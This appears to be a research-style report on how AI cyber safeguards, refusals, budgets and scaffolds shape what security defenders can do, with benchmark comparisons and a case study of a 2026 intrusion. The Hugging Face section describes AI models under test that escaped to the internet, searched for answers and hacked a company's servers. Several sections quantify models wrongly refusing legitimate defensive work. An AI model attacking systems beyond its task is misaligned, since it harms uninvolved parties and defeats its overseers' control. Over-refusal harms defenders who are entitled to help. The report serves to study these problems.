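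Controlled attacks also help a team decide what to fix first. Suppose a scanner reports 40 suspected memory errors in a hospital's booking system, and the developers have time to fix five this week. An error that gives an intruder control of the server should be fixed before one that only crashes a page, but the two can look alike until someone tries to exploit them.

After the repair, a tester can check the patch by running the same attack against the old and new versions. If the attack works only on the old version, the patch has probably closed that route. The test requires an attack that works on the old version, but an input that merely crashes it is often enough. A filter that blocked full exploits but let users reproduce crashes would therefore hinder ranking flaws more than checking patches. The CyberGym results suggest that Opus 4.8's filter hindered both.

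### What default access permits and blocks

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that its filter should allow or block, sorted by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems and hiding malware from antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. For example, a security team may need to hide malware on a test machine to check whether its alarms catch it. For users with default access, the filter also blocks penetration testing and exploit development, which the list classes as "high-risk dual use".

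"Low-risk dual use" covers work that helps defenders more often than it helps attackers, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other models and tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Only the "benign" group should pass freely, and Anthropic regards any block on it as a likely false positive. This group contains patching, firewall configuration, log analysis, threat hunting, incident response and malware reverse engineering.

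Opus 5, released later that month, lets customers search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic considers searching source code a normal part of writing software and searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. Penetration testing and exploit generation also remain blocked, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*.

This rule favours organisations that write software over those that buy it. A bank can use Opus 5 to search code that its own staff wrote. But it probably has only the compiled version of a commercial payments program, so the filter should block a search of that program. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons for such searches.

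Anthropic's guidance on malware is less consistent. Reverse engineering of malware is classed as benign in the July list, but on an October help page Anthropic warns that the filter may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation for users with default access. In a later version of the page, it lists malware analysis and incident response among the tasks for vetted users. Part of the difficulty may be that an analyst studying a virus and a criminal debugging one can submit the same code.

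AppSec Santa (2026), an application-security site, describes a block of this kind from the spring, after Anthropic added its filter to Opus 4.7. The writer asked which files a worm searched for, how it encoded stolen data and which servers it contacted. The filter blocked the request and linked to the verification programme, even though the worm targeted Claude Code, the tool the writer was using.

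### False refusals on current models

Anthropic measures trained refusals and filter blocks separately. To measure trained refusals, it gave its models 61 legitimate cyber requests in Claude Code, ten times each, with the deployment filter off. The requests included running network reconnaissance tools, testing websites for flaws and analysing the output of a penetration test. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each helped in 99.82% of their 610 runs, failing about once. Sonnet 5, a weaker model, helped in 91.55%, failing about 52 times.

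Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, compared with 89.00% for Opus 5, but the share of legitimate requests it helped with was 8.3 percentage points lower. Anthropic found a similar trade-off when it compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 5's trained refusals therefore block almost none of these requests. The filter may block many more for default customers, because testing a website for flaws looks a lot like penetration testing.

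To see how often filters interrupt harmless work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's.

This sample probably understates how often security teams are blocked. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already had filters, so people whose work was repeatedly blocked had less reason to keep using those models. Selecting only purely defensive conversations may also have excluded mixed work, such as building an exploit to test a patch.

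SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's filter to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Fable 5's launch figure was under 5% of sessions, so a cut of that size would leave under 0.75%. The real rate could differ because Anthropic later made Fable 5's filter stricter and one session can contain several interventions. Even with fewer interventions overall, a penetration tester still can't use Opus 5 to write exploits, though a programmer whose debugging used to trigger the filter may see nearly all the interruptions disappear.

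Fable 5 also diverted work that Anthropic meant to allow. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in initial tests Fable 5 automatically passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. He could still use that older model, which may be good enough for reading a log if its own filter allows the request.

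Outside cybersecurity, safeguards can lower a model's score very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The page has no such comparison for cybersecurity. On CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% "without safeguards". If that test uses source code, a score with safeguards on would be a good guide to how much flaw-finding ability ordinary customers now get.

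Users also complain that refusals are unpredictable. InternetUA reports that the same request can get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal the next, even after a user has passed a developer's checks. A person can try the request again, but a company will hesitate to build a nightly security scan on a service that may stop halfway.

One proposed remedy is to judge requests by what they would contribute to an attack or a defence instead of banning whole topics. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates each request on five dimensions: its contribution to an attack, the risk of that attack, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to need it. A request to reproduce a well-known crash might rate low on risk and high on defensive benefit,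 while a request for a new browser exploit would rate high on risk. The developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, but would have to do so openly.

### Refusals in a student competition

The best evidence broken down by task comes from older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They compared three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%, or 291 refusals.

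A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help". Three of the paper's authors checked it by reading 200 responses. The program marked 50% of them as refusals, the readers marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. That means about 65 of the 100 responses the program flagged were real refusals, and it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may be about right, even though many of the individual labels are wrong. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall rate. The program flagged only 12.2% of all conversations, so a sample in which it flagged half can hardly be typical. If its error rates were the same across the full set, about 189 of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals and it missed about 105 among the other 2,099, for a total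 of 294, almost exactly the original count.

The refusal rates for particular tasks are less reliable. The models apparently refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. But the program also counted a response as a refusal if it contained "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", and a helpful explanation of a suspicious file could easily contain either phrase. The malware figure is therefore probably too high, and the hardening figure may be as well.

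Keywords also determined the task labels. A prompt that matched several categories went into the one that came first on a fixed list, so a question about hardening a server after a malware infection would count as malware analysis. Task category on its own barely predicted refusals, which suggests that the categories with the highest refusal rates contained few of the prompts.

Attack vocabulary was more clearly associated with refusal. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of 11 words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they did not match the prompts in pairs, so students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for more dangerous things.

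The listed words also account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one, and that the models refused about 36 of those. Roughly seven in eight refusals therefore involved none of the words. The researchers' attempts to predict refusals are consistent with this. They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Attack words and claims of authorisation together reached only 0.572, while embeddings, which represent a prompt's overall meaning as a list of numbers, reached 0.827. Avoiding the word "exploit" would probably not spare a defender most of the refusals.

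Surprisingly, the models refused more often when users mentioned permission or a defensive role, for instance by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defending side). They refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others. The rate rose to 50% when such prompts also contained attack vocabulary, but the published figures imply that there were only about ten prompts of this kind.

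To test whether the claim itself caused refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove it from the refused prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall might be chance, because models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and the researchers retried only refused prompts, so the rate could not have risen. They don't report resending the original prompts unchanged, which would have shown how much of the fall was chance.

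Another problem is that the researchers describe every prompt in the set as legitimate defence, but in their published example the user requested an attack tool and did not claim that anyone had authorised the work. The user asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, "to train our cyber athletes". The rewritten version kept the tool but changed the stated purpose to improving skills.

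Developers have good reason to distrust claims of authorisation, since attackers can make them too. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists as a weakness the model's somewhat greater readiness than Opus 5 to accept such claims when they can't be verified. A model that ignored these claims would treat honest and dishonest users alike. But if a model refuses more often when a user claims authorisation, as the 2024 models may have done, it penalises defenders who explain themselves.

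The study is a poor guide to refusal rates in late 2026. Its models came out before Anthropic put cyber filters on its Opus models, so it probably measured mostly trained refusals. Opus 5 almost never makes such refusals on Anthropic's own set of legitimate requests. Those requests differ from the students', so comparing the results doesn't show exactly how far refusals have fallen, but the filter is now more likely than a trained refusal to block a defender.

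Campbell and colleagues also warn about automated defence, though they didn't test it. A person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may fail without telling anyone and leave a system exposed. If refusals were independent and occurred at the study's rates, an agent that had to investigate a break-in, analyse the malware and then harden the machine would complete all three tasks without a refusal only about 30% of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562). Current models would probably do better. Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so it is unknown how much the refusals harmed the students' defence.

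### Defensive tasks from least to most affected

The table ranks defensive tasks roughly by surviving share, which is the tested score with default safeguards on divided by the score with them off. Only three rows have measurements, all from models older than Opus 5. The zero for penetration testing combines the exploit-building results with Anthropic's test of Fable 5 set to block. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model also made no progress on reconnaissance or moving between machines in that test.

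The order of the other rows is provisional because it is based on Anthropic's stated policy and the reported interruptions. The last column gives the competition study's refusal rates, which cover trained refusals in 2024 models and can't be used to fill in the missing shares.

| Defensive task | Anthropic's default policy in late 2026 | Share of tested score that survives | Refusal rate, 2024 models |
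|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis and alert triage | Allowed | No data | 0% (log analysis) |
| Code review and patching known flaws | Allowed | No data | No data |
| System hardening | Allowed | No data | 43.8% |
| Searching source code for flaws | Allowed since Opus 5 | No data | 22.7% (all vulnerability assessment) |
| Incident response | Classed as benign, also listed for vetted users | No data | 18.9% |
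| Malware analysis | Classed as benign, but may be interrupted | No data | 34.3% |
| Finding a flaw and taking the first steps towards an exploit | Search allowed in source code, exploit blocked | 27% (Opus 4.8) | No data |
| Reproducing a reported flaw | Exploit validation may be interrupted | 10% (Opus 4.7), 1% (Opus 4.8) | No data |
| Searching compiled programs for flaws | Blocked | No data | No data |
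| Penetration testing and building exploits | Blocked | 0% (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5) | No data |

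## Tools, time and money

A request that gets past every safeguard can still fail because the user has a poor scaffold or runs out of budget. Defenders with money or skilled staff can fix either of these without the developer's permission, so the problems may persist at some organisations but not others.

### How scores rise with budget

Anthropic reported an early example in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). Under the public CyberGym leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws. Without that limit, and with 30 attempts per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%. The 30 attempts cost about $45 per flaw, or $1.50 each, so most of the gain probably came from repetition rather than from longer attempts. Repetition also raised the share of projects in which the model found a previously unknown flaw, from 5% to over 33%.

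Building exploits costs more. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per ExploitGym task on average, and $22.99 on the tasks it solved. All 898 tasks therefore cost about $31,000, or $259 for each of the 120 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 cost less per task, at $21.76, but built only 15 exploits, so each one cost about $1,300.

Those runs stopped after two hours. GPT-5.5 was still working then on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a six-hour limit for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview kept gaining well past two hours and never reached a clear plateau. A defender who stopped every run after half an hour would have lost almost none of Opus 4.6's exploits but many of Mythos Preview's, since Mythos Preview's successes in the two-hour test took 55 minutes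 on average.

Newer models generally gain more from a larger token budget, according to *More compute, more capability*, an analysis by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It measures each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled human would take to do cyber tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' time horizons from about 2 hours to about 14.

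The effect on an ordinary score was smaller, because only about 8% of the tasks needed 10 million tokens or more. A defender with a small budget may therefore get close to the tested score on short jobs, such as reproducing a crash, and fall far below it on long ones. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

A defender with a large token budget also needs a scaffold that can handle long runs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the AI Security Institute raised its token limit to 50 million, it added a tool that compresses the history of the run to fit. Without a similar tool, a defender could pay for a large budget and get little from it.

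Extra spending may improve scores less on defensive tasks than on attack tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and on 31 questions about two simulated break-ins, which the models answered by searching security logs. Most attempts had a limit of $2.10. The researchers also calculated each model's score with every attempt costing more than $0.80 counted as a failure. For Claude Opus 4.8, allowing more than $0.80 per attempt raised the puzzle score from 55.6% to 74.4%, but the log score only from 91.3% to 93.9%. Doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the log score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, by less than one percentage point.

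Kassianik and colleagues conclude that log investigations depend more on careful searching than on spending, but their results are mixed. Spending above $0.80 raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.9 points on the log questions and only 2.6 on the puzzles. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the log questions, and it could earn half the points without access to the logs, perhaps because the public dataset was in its training data.

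### Repeated attempts

A 10% chance of success on each independent attempt becomes a chance of about 96% over 30 attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰). But an average score of 10% on a set of tasks does not imply that 30 attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Suppose the model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. It still averages 10% on a single attempt, but after 30 attempts it will have solved just under 50% of the tasks, and more attempts cannot take it past 50%.

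In general, if pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt and there are N tasks, the expected share solved after k attempts is

1 − [(1 − p₁)ᵏ + (1 − p₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − p_N)ᵏ] / N

As k grows, this approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance at all.

Sonnet 4.5's results on CyberGym look more like the uneven case. With a 28.9% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them in 30 attempts. It left a third unsolved, so its chance on those tasks must have been tiny or zero. The search for unknown flaws shows the same pattern. An equal 5% chance on every project would have produced a success rate of about 79% after 30 attempts, more than twice what Anthropic reported. A defender therefore can't tell from a single-attempt score how much retrying would help.

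Many short attempts are also not always the best use of a fixed budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter ones of the same total length. Splitting the budget worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where the model builds on its own earlier work. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but exploit-building seems closer to software engineering than to question answering.

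The tester may also give the model help that a defender cannot give. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model learned whether each answer was correct and could retry if it was wrong. A penetration tester has nearly the same advantage, because an exploit visibly works or fails. An analyst deciding whether a strange login came from an intruder or a travelling employee gets no such feedback, so repeated attempts may only produce differing opinions.

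### What the limit counts

A test can limit steps, tokens, hours or dollars, and the choice can change which model looks better. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, describes how XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on old versions of open-source programs in which it had already found flaws. When each model had a fixed number of steps, Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. When XBOW counted tokens instead, Opus 4.7 was ahead. Opus 4.6 tended to write long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took smaller steps that used fewer tokens.

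The vendor ran this test on its own tasks and in its own scaffold, so other users may not see the same reversal. But any test with a step limit could have the same problem, including ExploitBench with its 300 turns. Step size doesn't explain Opus 4.7's poor result on ExploitGym, which limited time, because the model's runs there ended after 14 minutes on average.

Counting tokens can mislead a buyer too, because token prices differ between models. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran several OpenAI models twice through 104 web-hacking tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens over the two passes and GPT-5.2 used 289 million. Yet a pass with GPT-5.5 cost about $70, compared with $50 for GPT-5.2. The tasks GPT-5.5 failed cost an average of $3.47 each, and those it solved cost $0.44.

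### The same model in different scaffolds

Dhakal and colleagues also held the model fixed and changed the scaffold. With GPT-5 and a limit of $0.75 per task, Codex solved 70 of the 104 tasks in each of two passes. Two other general coding tools solved fewer, with OpenCode solving 57 and 54 and Pi solving 58 and 46. Codex spent more than twice as much as either, partly because the others stopped sooner on many tasks, so some of its lead comes from the extra spending.

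Scaffolds built for hacking raised scores only a little. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, compared with an average of 67.3% for Codex. PentestGPT V2, which keeps a memory and searches through possible attacks, scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, compared with 79.8% for Codex. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from published papers rather than rerunning the systems, so other differences in the tests may explain part of these gaps. Plain Codex with GPT-5 scored 77.9% when it was run twice and credited with every task it solved at least once, slightly more than MAPTA but at more than twice the cost.

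Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its score. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 raised the score by 25 points, or by about 18 when counting only successes that cost $0.75 or less. A team that already has a good coding tool may therefore gain more from a newer model than from a specialised scaffold, as long as the newer model's filter doesn't block the work.

General tools did even better in a vendor's study. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model from the security firm Alias Robotics in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, while CAI, a security scaffold the firm helped develop, solved 7. CAI stops after 100 turns, which may have lowered its score. Claude Code cost three times as much to run as Codex. A system that let several scaffolds share their findings solved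 19.

Specialised scaffolds seem to help more on long, open-ended work than on short tasks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested several on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, giving points for the difficulty and severity of the flaws found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which runs many sub-agents and summarises its progress so it can work for hours. It scored 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. On Cybench's short puzzles, ARTEMIS beat CyAgent by only 2.7 points, which Lin and colleagues attributed to chance.

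Time accounts for some of the difference on the live network. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, while the researchers scored ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. Refusals also contributed. GPT-5 refused the task in MAPTA and found nothing, but it did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The effects of scaffold and safeguards therefore overlap, and a scaffold that does well on web puzzles can find nothing on a real network.

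Scaffolds also matter for repairing software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines leaderboard entries for SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs. For models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 15.6 points. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and software updates probably explain only part of the gap.

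| Tasks | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 web-hacking tasks (Dhakal and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 50.0% (Pi) | 67.3% (Codex) |
| 33 Cybench puzzles (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | alias2-mini | 21.2% (CAI) | 45.5% (Claude Code, Codex) |
| Cybench puzzles (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 45.9% (CyAgent) | 48.6% (ARTEMIS) |
| Live university network (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 0 points (MAPTA) | 53.2 points (ARTEMIS) |
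| SWE-bench bug fixes (*Coding Agents Have Converged*) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 63.4% |

Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar model rankings are across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web. Neither benchmark is a cyber test, but a defender choosing a model would be wise to try it in the scaffold the team will use.

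### Whether testers really have better tools

Testers often have no better scaffolds than defenders, which removes one reason a score might overstate a defender's results. More money for testers would be another. ExploitGym ran its models in ordinary products such as Codex and Claude Code, with no special tools for analysing flaws. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of attacks on realistic networks, also uses these two products, with the common attack tools from Kali Linux, a free system for penetration testers. It stops a model after two hours or after 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task, whichever comes first. A well-equipped defender could beat scores produced under these conditions.

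Some defenders already build better scaffolds than these. XBOW gives its models a memory and a structured way of working, and switches models when a better one appears. Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS so that defenders could use it. Running it with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester, but only 55% of the flaws it reported in that setup were valid.

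Large token budgets are also cheaper than they sound. In Dhakal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 cost about $1.35 per million tokens. At that rate, a run of 50 million tokens would cost about $68, though the actual cost depends on how much text the model rereads at a discounted price. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If that held for exploit-building, a result that cost $35 in May 2026 would cost between $3.50 and $7 a year later. Buyers who always want the newest model save much less. In Codex, a pass through the same 104 tasks cost $28 with GPT-5 and $70 with GPT-5.5.

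### What security teams use and spend

Surveys show that most security teams now use some AI, but fewer practitioners use it every day. FM Magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that 78% of respondents to a 2026 SANS Institute survey said they actively used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. The survey sampled 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives, according to the Journal of Accountancy. ITPro's *Despite the hype, cybersecurity teams are still taking a cautious approach* reports on a study by ISC2, a professional body, in which only three in ten practitioners used AI tools in their daily work and another 42% were exploring or testing them.

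Defenders' AI tools often differ from the agents in the tests. In a survey by the software company Sembi (2026), 50.5% of respondents used AI for detection, 44.7% used AI-assisted code editors, and 34% used large language models. In many detection products, the vendor chooses the model, the scaffold and the amount of computing, so the customer can't improve them. Teams also have many other tools to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Embrace AI, Just Not at the Scale Marketing Suggests* describes a survey of 506 security leaders and practitioners, which found that 45% of organisations used six or more security operations tools.

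EY's *The AI landscape in cybersecurity* reports that 67% of senior security leaders who already used AI for security expected to be spending at least $5 million within two years. GPT-5.5's entire ExploitGym run would cost 0.6% of that sum. But 85% of these leaders considered their current budget too small to meet AI-enabled threats. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that big companies have sharply raised planned spending on models that detect vulnerabilities.

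A small company may have to use its engineers' time instead. After a series of security incidents within 48 hours, the head of the software startup Atomicwork told about 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security, according to The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. None of these surveys reports how many tokens a team spends on a task, how often it retries or which scaffold it uses, so they can't be used to estimate the score a typical defender could achieve in practice.

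For many teams, checking the results costs far more than running the model. *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate from the security vendor Contrast Security that scanning two million lines of code with AI costs about $315 in tokens, while checking the findings costs $128,000. Even if the vendor's figure for checking is ten times too high, checking still costs about 40 times as much as the scan. A larger token budget would raise the cost of checking by producing more findings.

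The claim that defenders have worse tools therefore doesn't apply to penetration-testing firms, large banks or software companies with their own security engineers. It still applies to organisations that have nobody to set up an agent, those that get AI only inside a product they bought, and those whose staff can't keep up with the findings. A hospital with two IT staff and 40 suspected memory errors could probably afford 30 attempts at reproducing each error, which would cost $1,800 in total at Sonnet 4.5's 2025 prices. But the two staff would then have to decide which crashes mattered, get them fixed and test the repairs.

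## When the hosted model refuses: the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has more computing power and AI expertise than most defenders. When it investigated a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, the commercial models it tried first blocked the work. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models taking a capability test with safeguards off, while Hugging Face had begun its defence with models under the restrictions that apply to customers.

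### The tester's side

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' exploit-building test, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that neither model had the company's deployment filter, usual standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that it had also reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests. Some runs had far larger reasoning budgets than any OpenAI product offers.

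The models reached the internet on July 8 and searched for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

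OpenAI says its production filter would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also gave the models the scaffold and instructions of Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers, but its claim about the filter fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 built no exploits with the filter on. The research model, which did most of the damage, was not available to customers in any form.

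### The defender's side

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system helped to detect the intrusion. The responders then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

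The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. They used the model to rebuild the timeline, identify the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

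The disclosure did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The security vendor PromptArmor quotes Hugging Face as later saying that the models refused "a large part of that work", so some requests may have gone through.

Even a partial refusal can spoil an investigation. Suppose the responders had split the log into 170 batches of 100 events and the filter had blocked 17 batches. They could have read nine-tenths of the log, but the missing tenth would probably have included the most dangerous commands, because a cyber filter is designed to detect those.

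Anthropic's stated policy is to allow log analysis and incident response. But the log of a successful attack consists largely of attack commands, which are more likely to trigger a filter than a list of failed logins is. The filter may therefore allow routine log analysis but block the same work during a break-in.

### How far one company's account goes

Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that the disclosure is Hugging Face's own account, not an independent audit, and that it doesn't show that the blocks delayed containment. The comparison of hours with days doesn't show a delay either, because it compares GLM-5.2 with the usual way of working, not with the models that refused. The time lost can't be calculated from the disclosure, which doesn't include how long the responders spent on blocked requests and on setting up GLM-5.2, or how fast the first models would have been.

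It also gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's reading of the log, although OpenAI's report allows a partial check. When the companies compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its models' files. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and an outside account that the models had used. The investigation was evidently right on these points, but it is unclear how much of that work GLM-5.2 did and how much the staff did.

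Other people have described similar refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to review the security of the writer's own project, while the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 completed the review. Krell, of Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer models' safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code, and that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 for security work. These accounts make it unlikely that Hugging Face's experience was a one-off, but they don't establish how common such refusals are, because people whose requests go through have little reason to write about it.

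The filters have also changed since then. Opus 5, released later in July, has a less intrusive filter than Fable 5, so it might block fewer of the same logs.

The case also does not show whether vetted access in advance would have prevented the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the incident. If the models that refused were Claude models, joining that programme earlier would not have unlocked them. Hugging Face would have needed approval from Anthropic or would have had to move the work to OpenAI's models. Testing whether either option would have worked would require running the same logs through an approved account.

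Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers. The remark carries some weight because the company's business depends heavily on open models, so it had a commercial reason to say the opposite. The reasoning is also sound, because a filter can stop enough attackers to justify blocking some investigations, especially if the investigators have something else to use.

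### When a weaker model is the better choice

Let H be a hosted model's score with safeguards off, r the share of that score that survives when they are on, and L the open-weight model's score on the same tasks. Switching to the open-weight model raises the defender's usable score when

L > r × H, or equivalently r < L / H.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives values for H and L. CAISI turned off the hosted models' deployment filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. The last two columns of the table give L / H. If the surviving share is below this ratio, GLM-5.2 is the better choice.

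| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Break-even share, Opus 4.8 | Break-even share, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (steps towards an exploit) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 56% | 53% |
| CTF-Archive (hard capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 81% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 86% | 93% |

GLM-5.2 is much better at building exploits than Opus 4.8 on a default account. Anthropic reported that its safeguards blocked the vast majority of Opus 4.8's exploit development, leaving far less than the 56% of successes it would need to match GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 should usually stay ahead on ordinary bug fixes, since GLM-5.2 would catch up only if the safeguards blocked about 14% of Opus 4.8's successes. A security team could reasonably use GLM-5.2 to build exploits and Opus 4.8 to fix bugs.

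None of these tests measures log analysis. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 did much better on log questions than on hacking puzzles, so a defender may lose relatively little by using a weaker model to read and sort log entries.

A defender can also use both models, sending each task to the hosted one and passing on whatever it refuses. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, the expected score is

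r × H + (1 − r) × L.

If refusals left Opus 4.8 with 20% of its ExploitBench score, it would score 7.6% alone, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2 alone and 24.7% for the two together. Adding Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 would gain only 3.3 percentage points, which may not justify sending a company's stolen passwords to an outside provider.

GLM-5.2 has trained refusals too. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks without a malicious purpose. Defenders and attackers who run the model privately have no provider's filter to get past and can remove the trained refusals.

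CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. That four-month lag is at the short end of the AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the lag is commonly thought to be three to six months. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with GLM-5.2's 21.4%.

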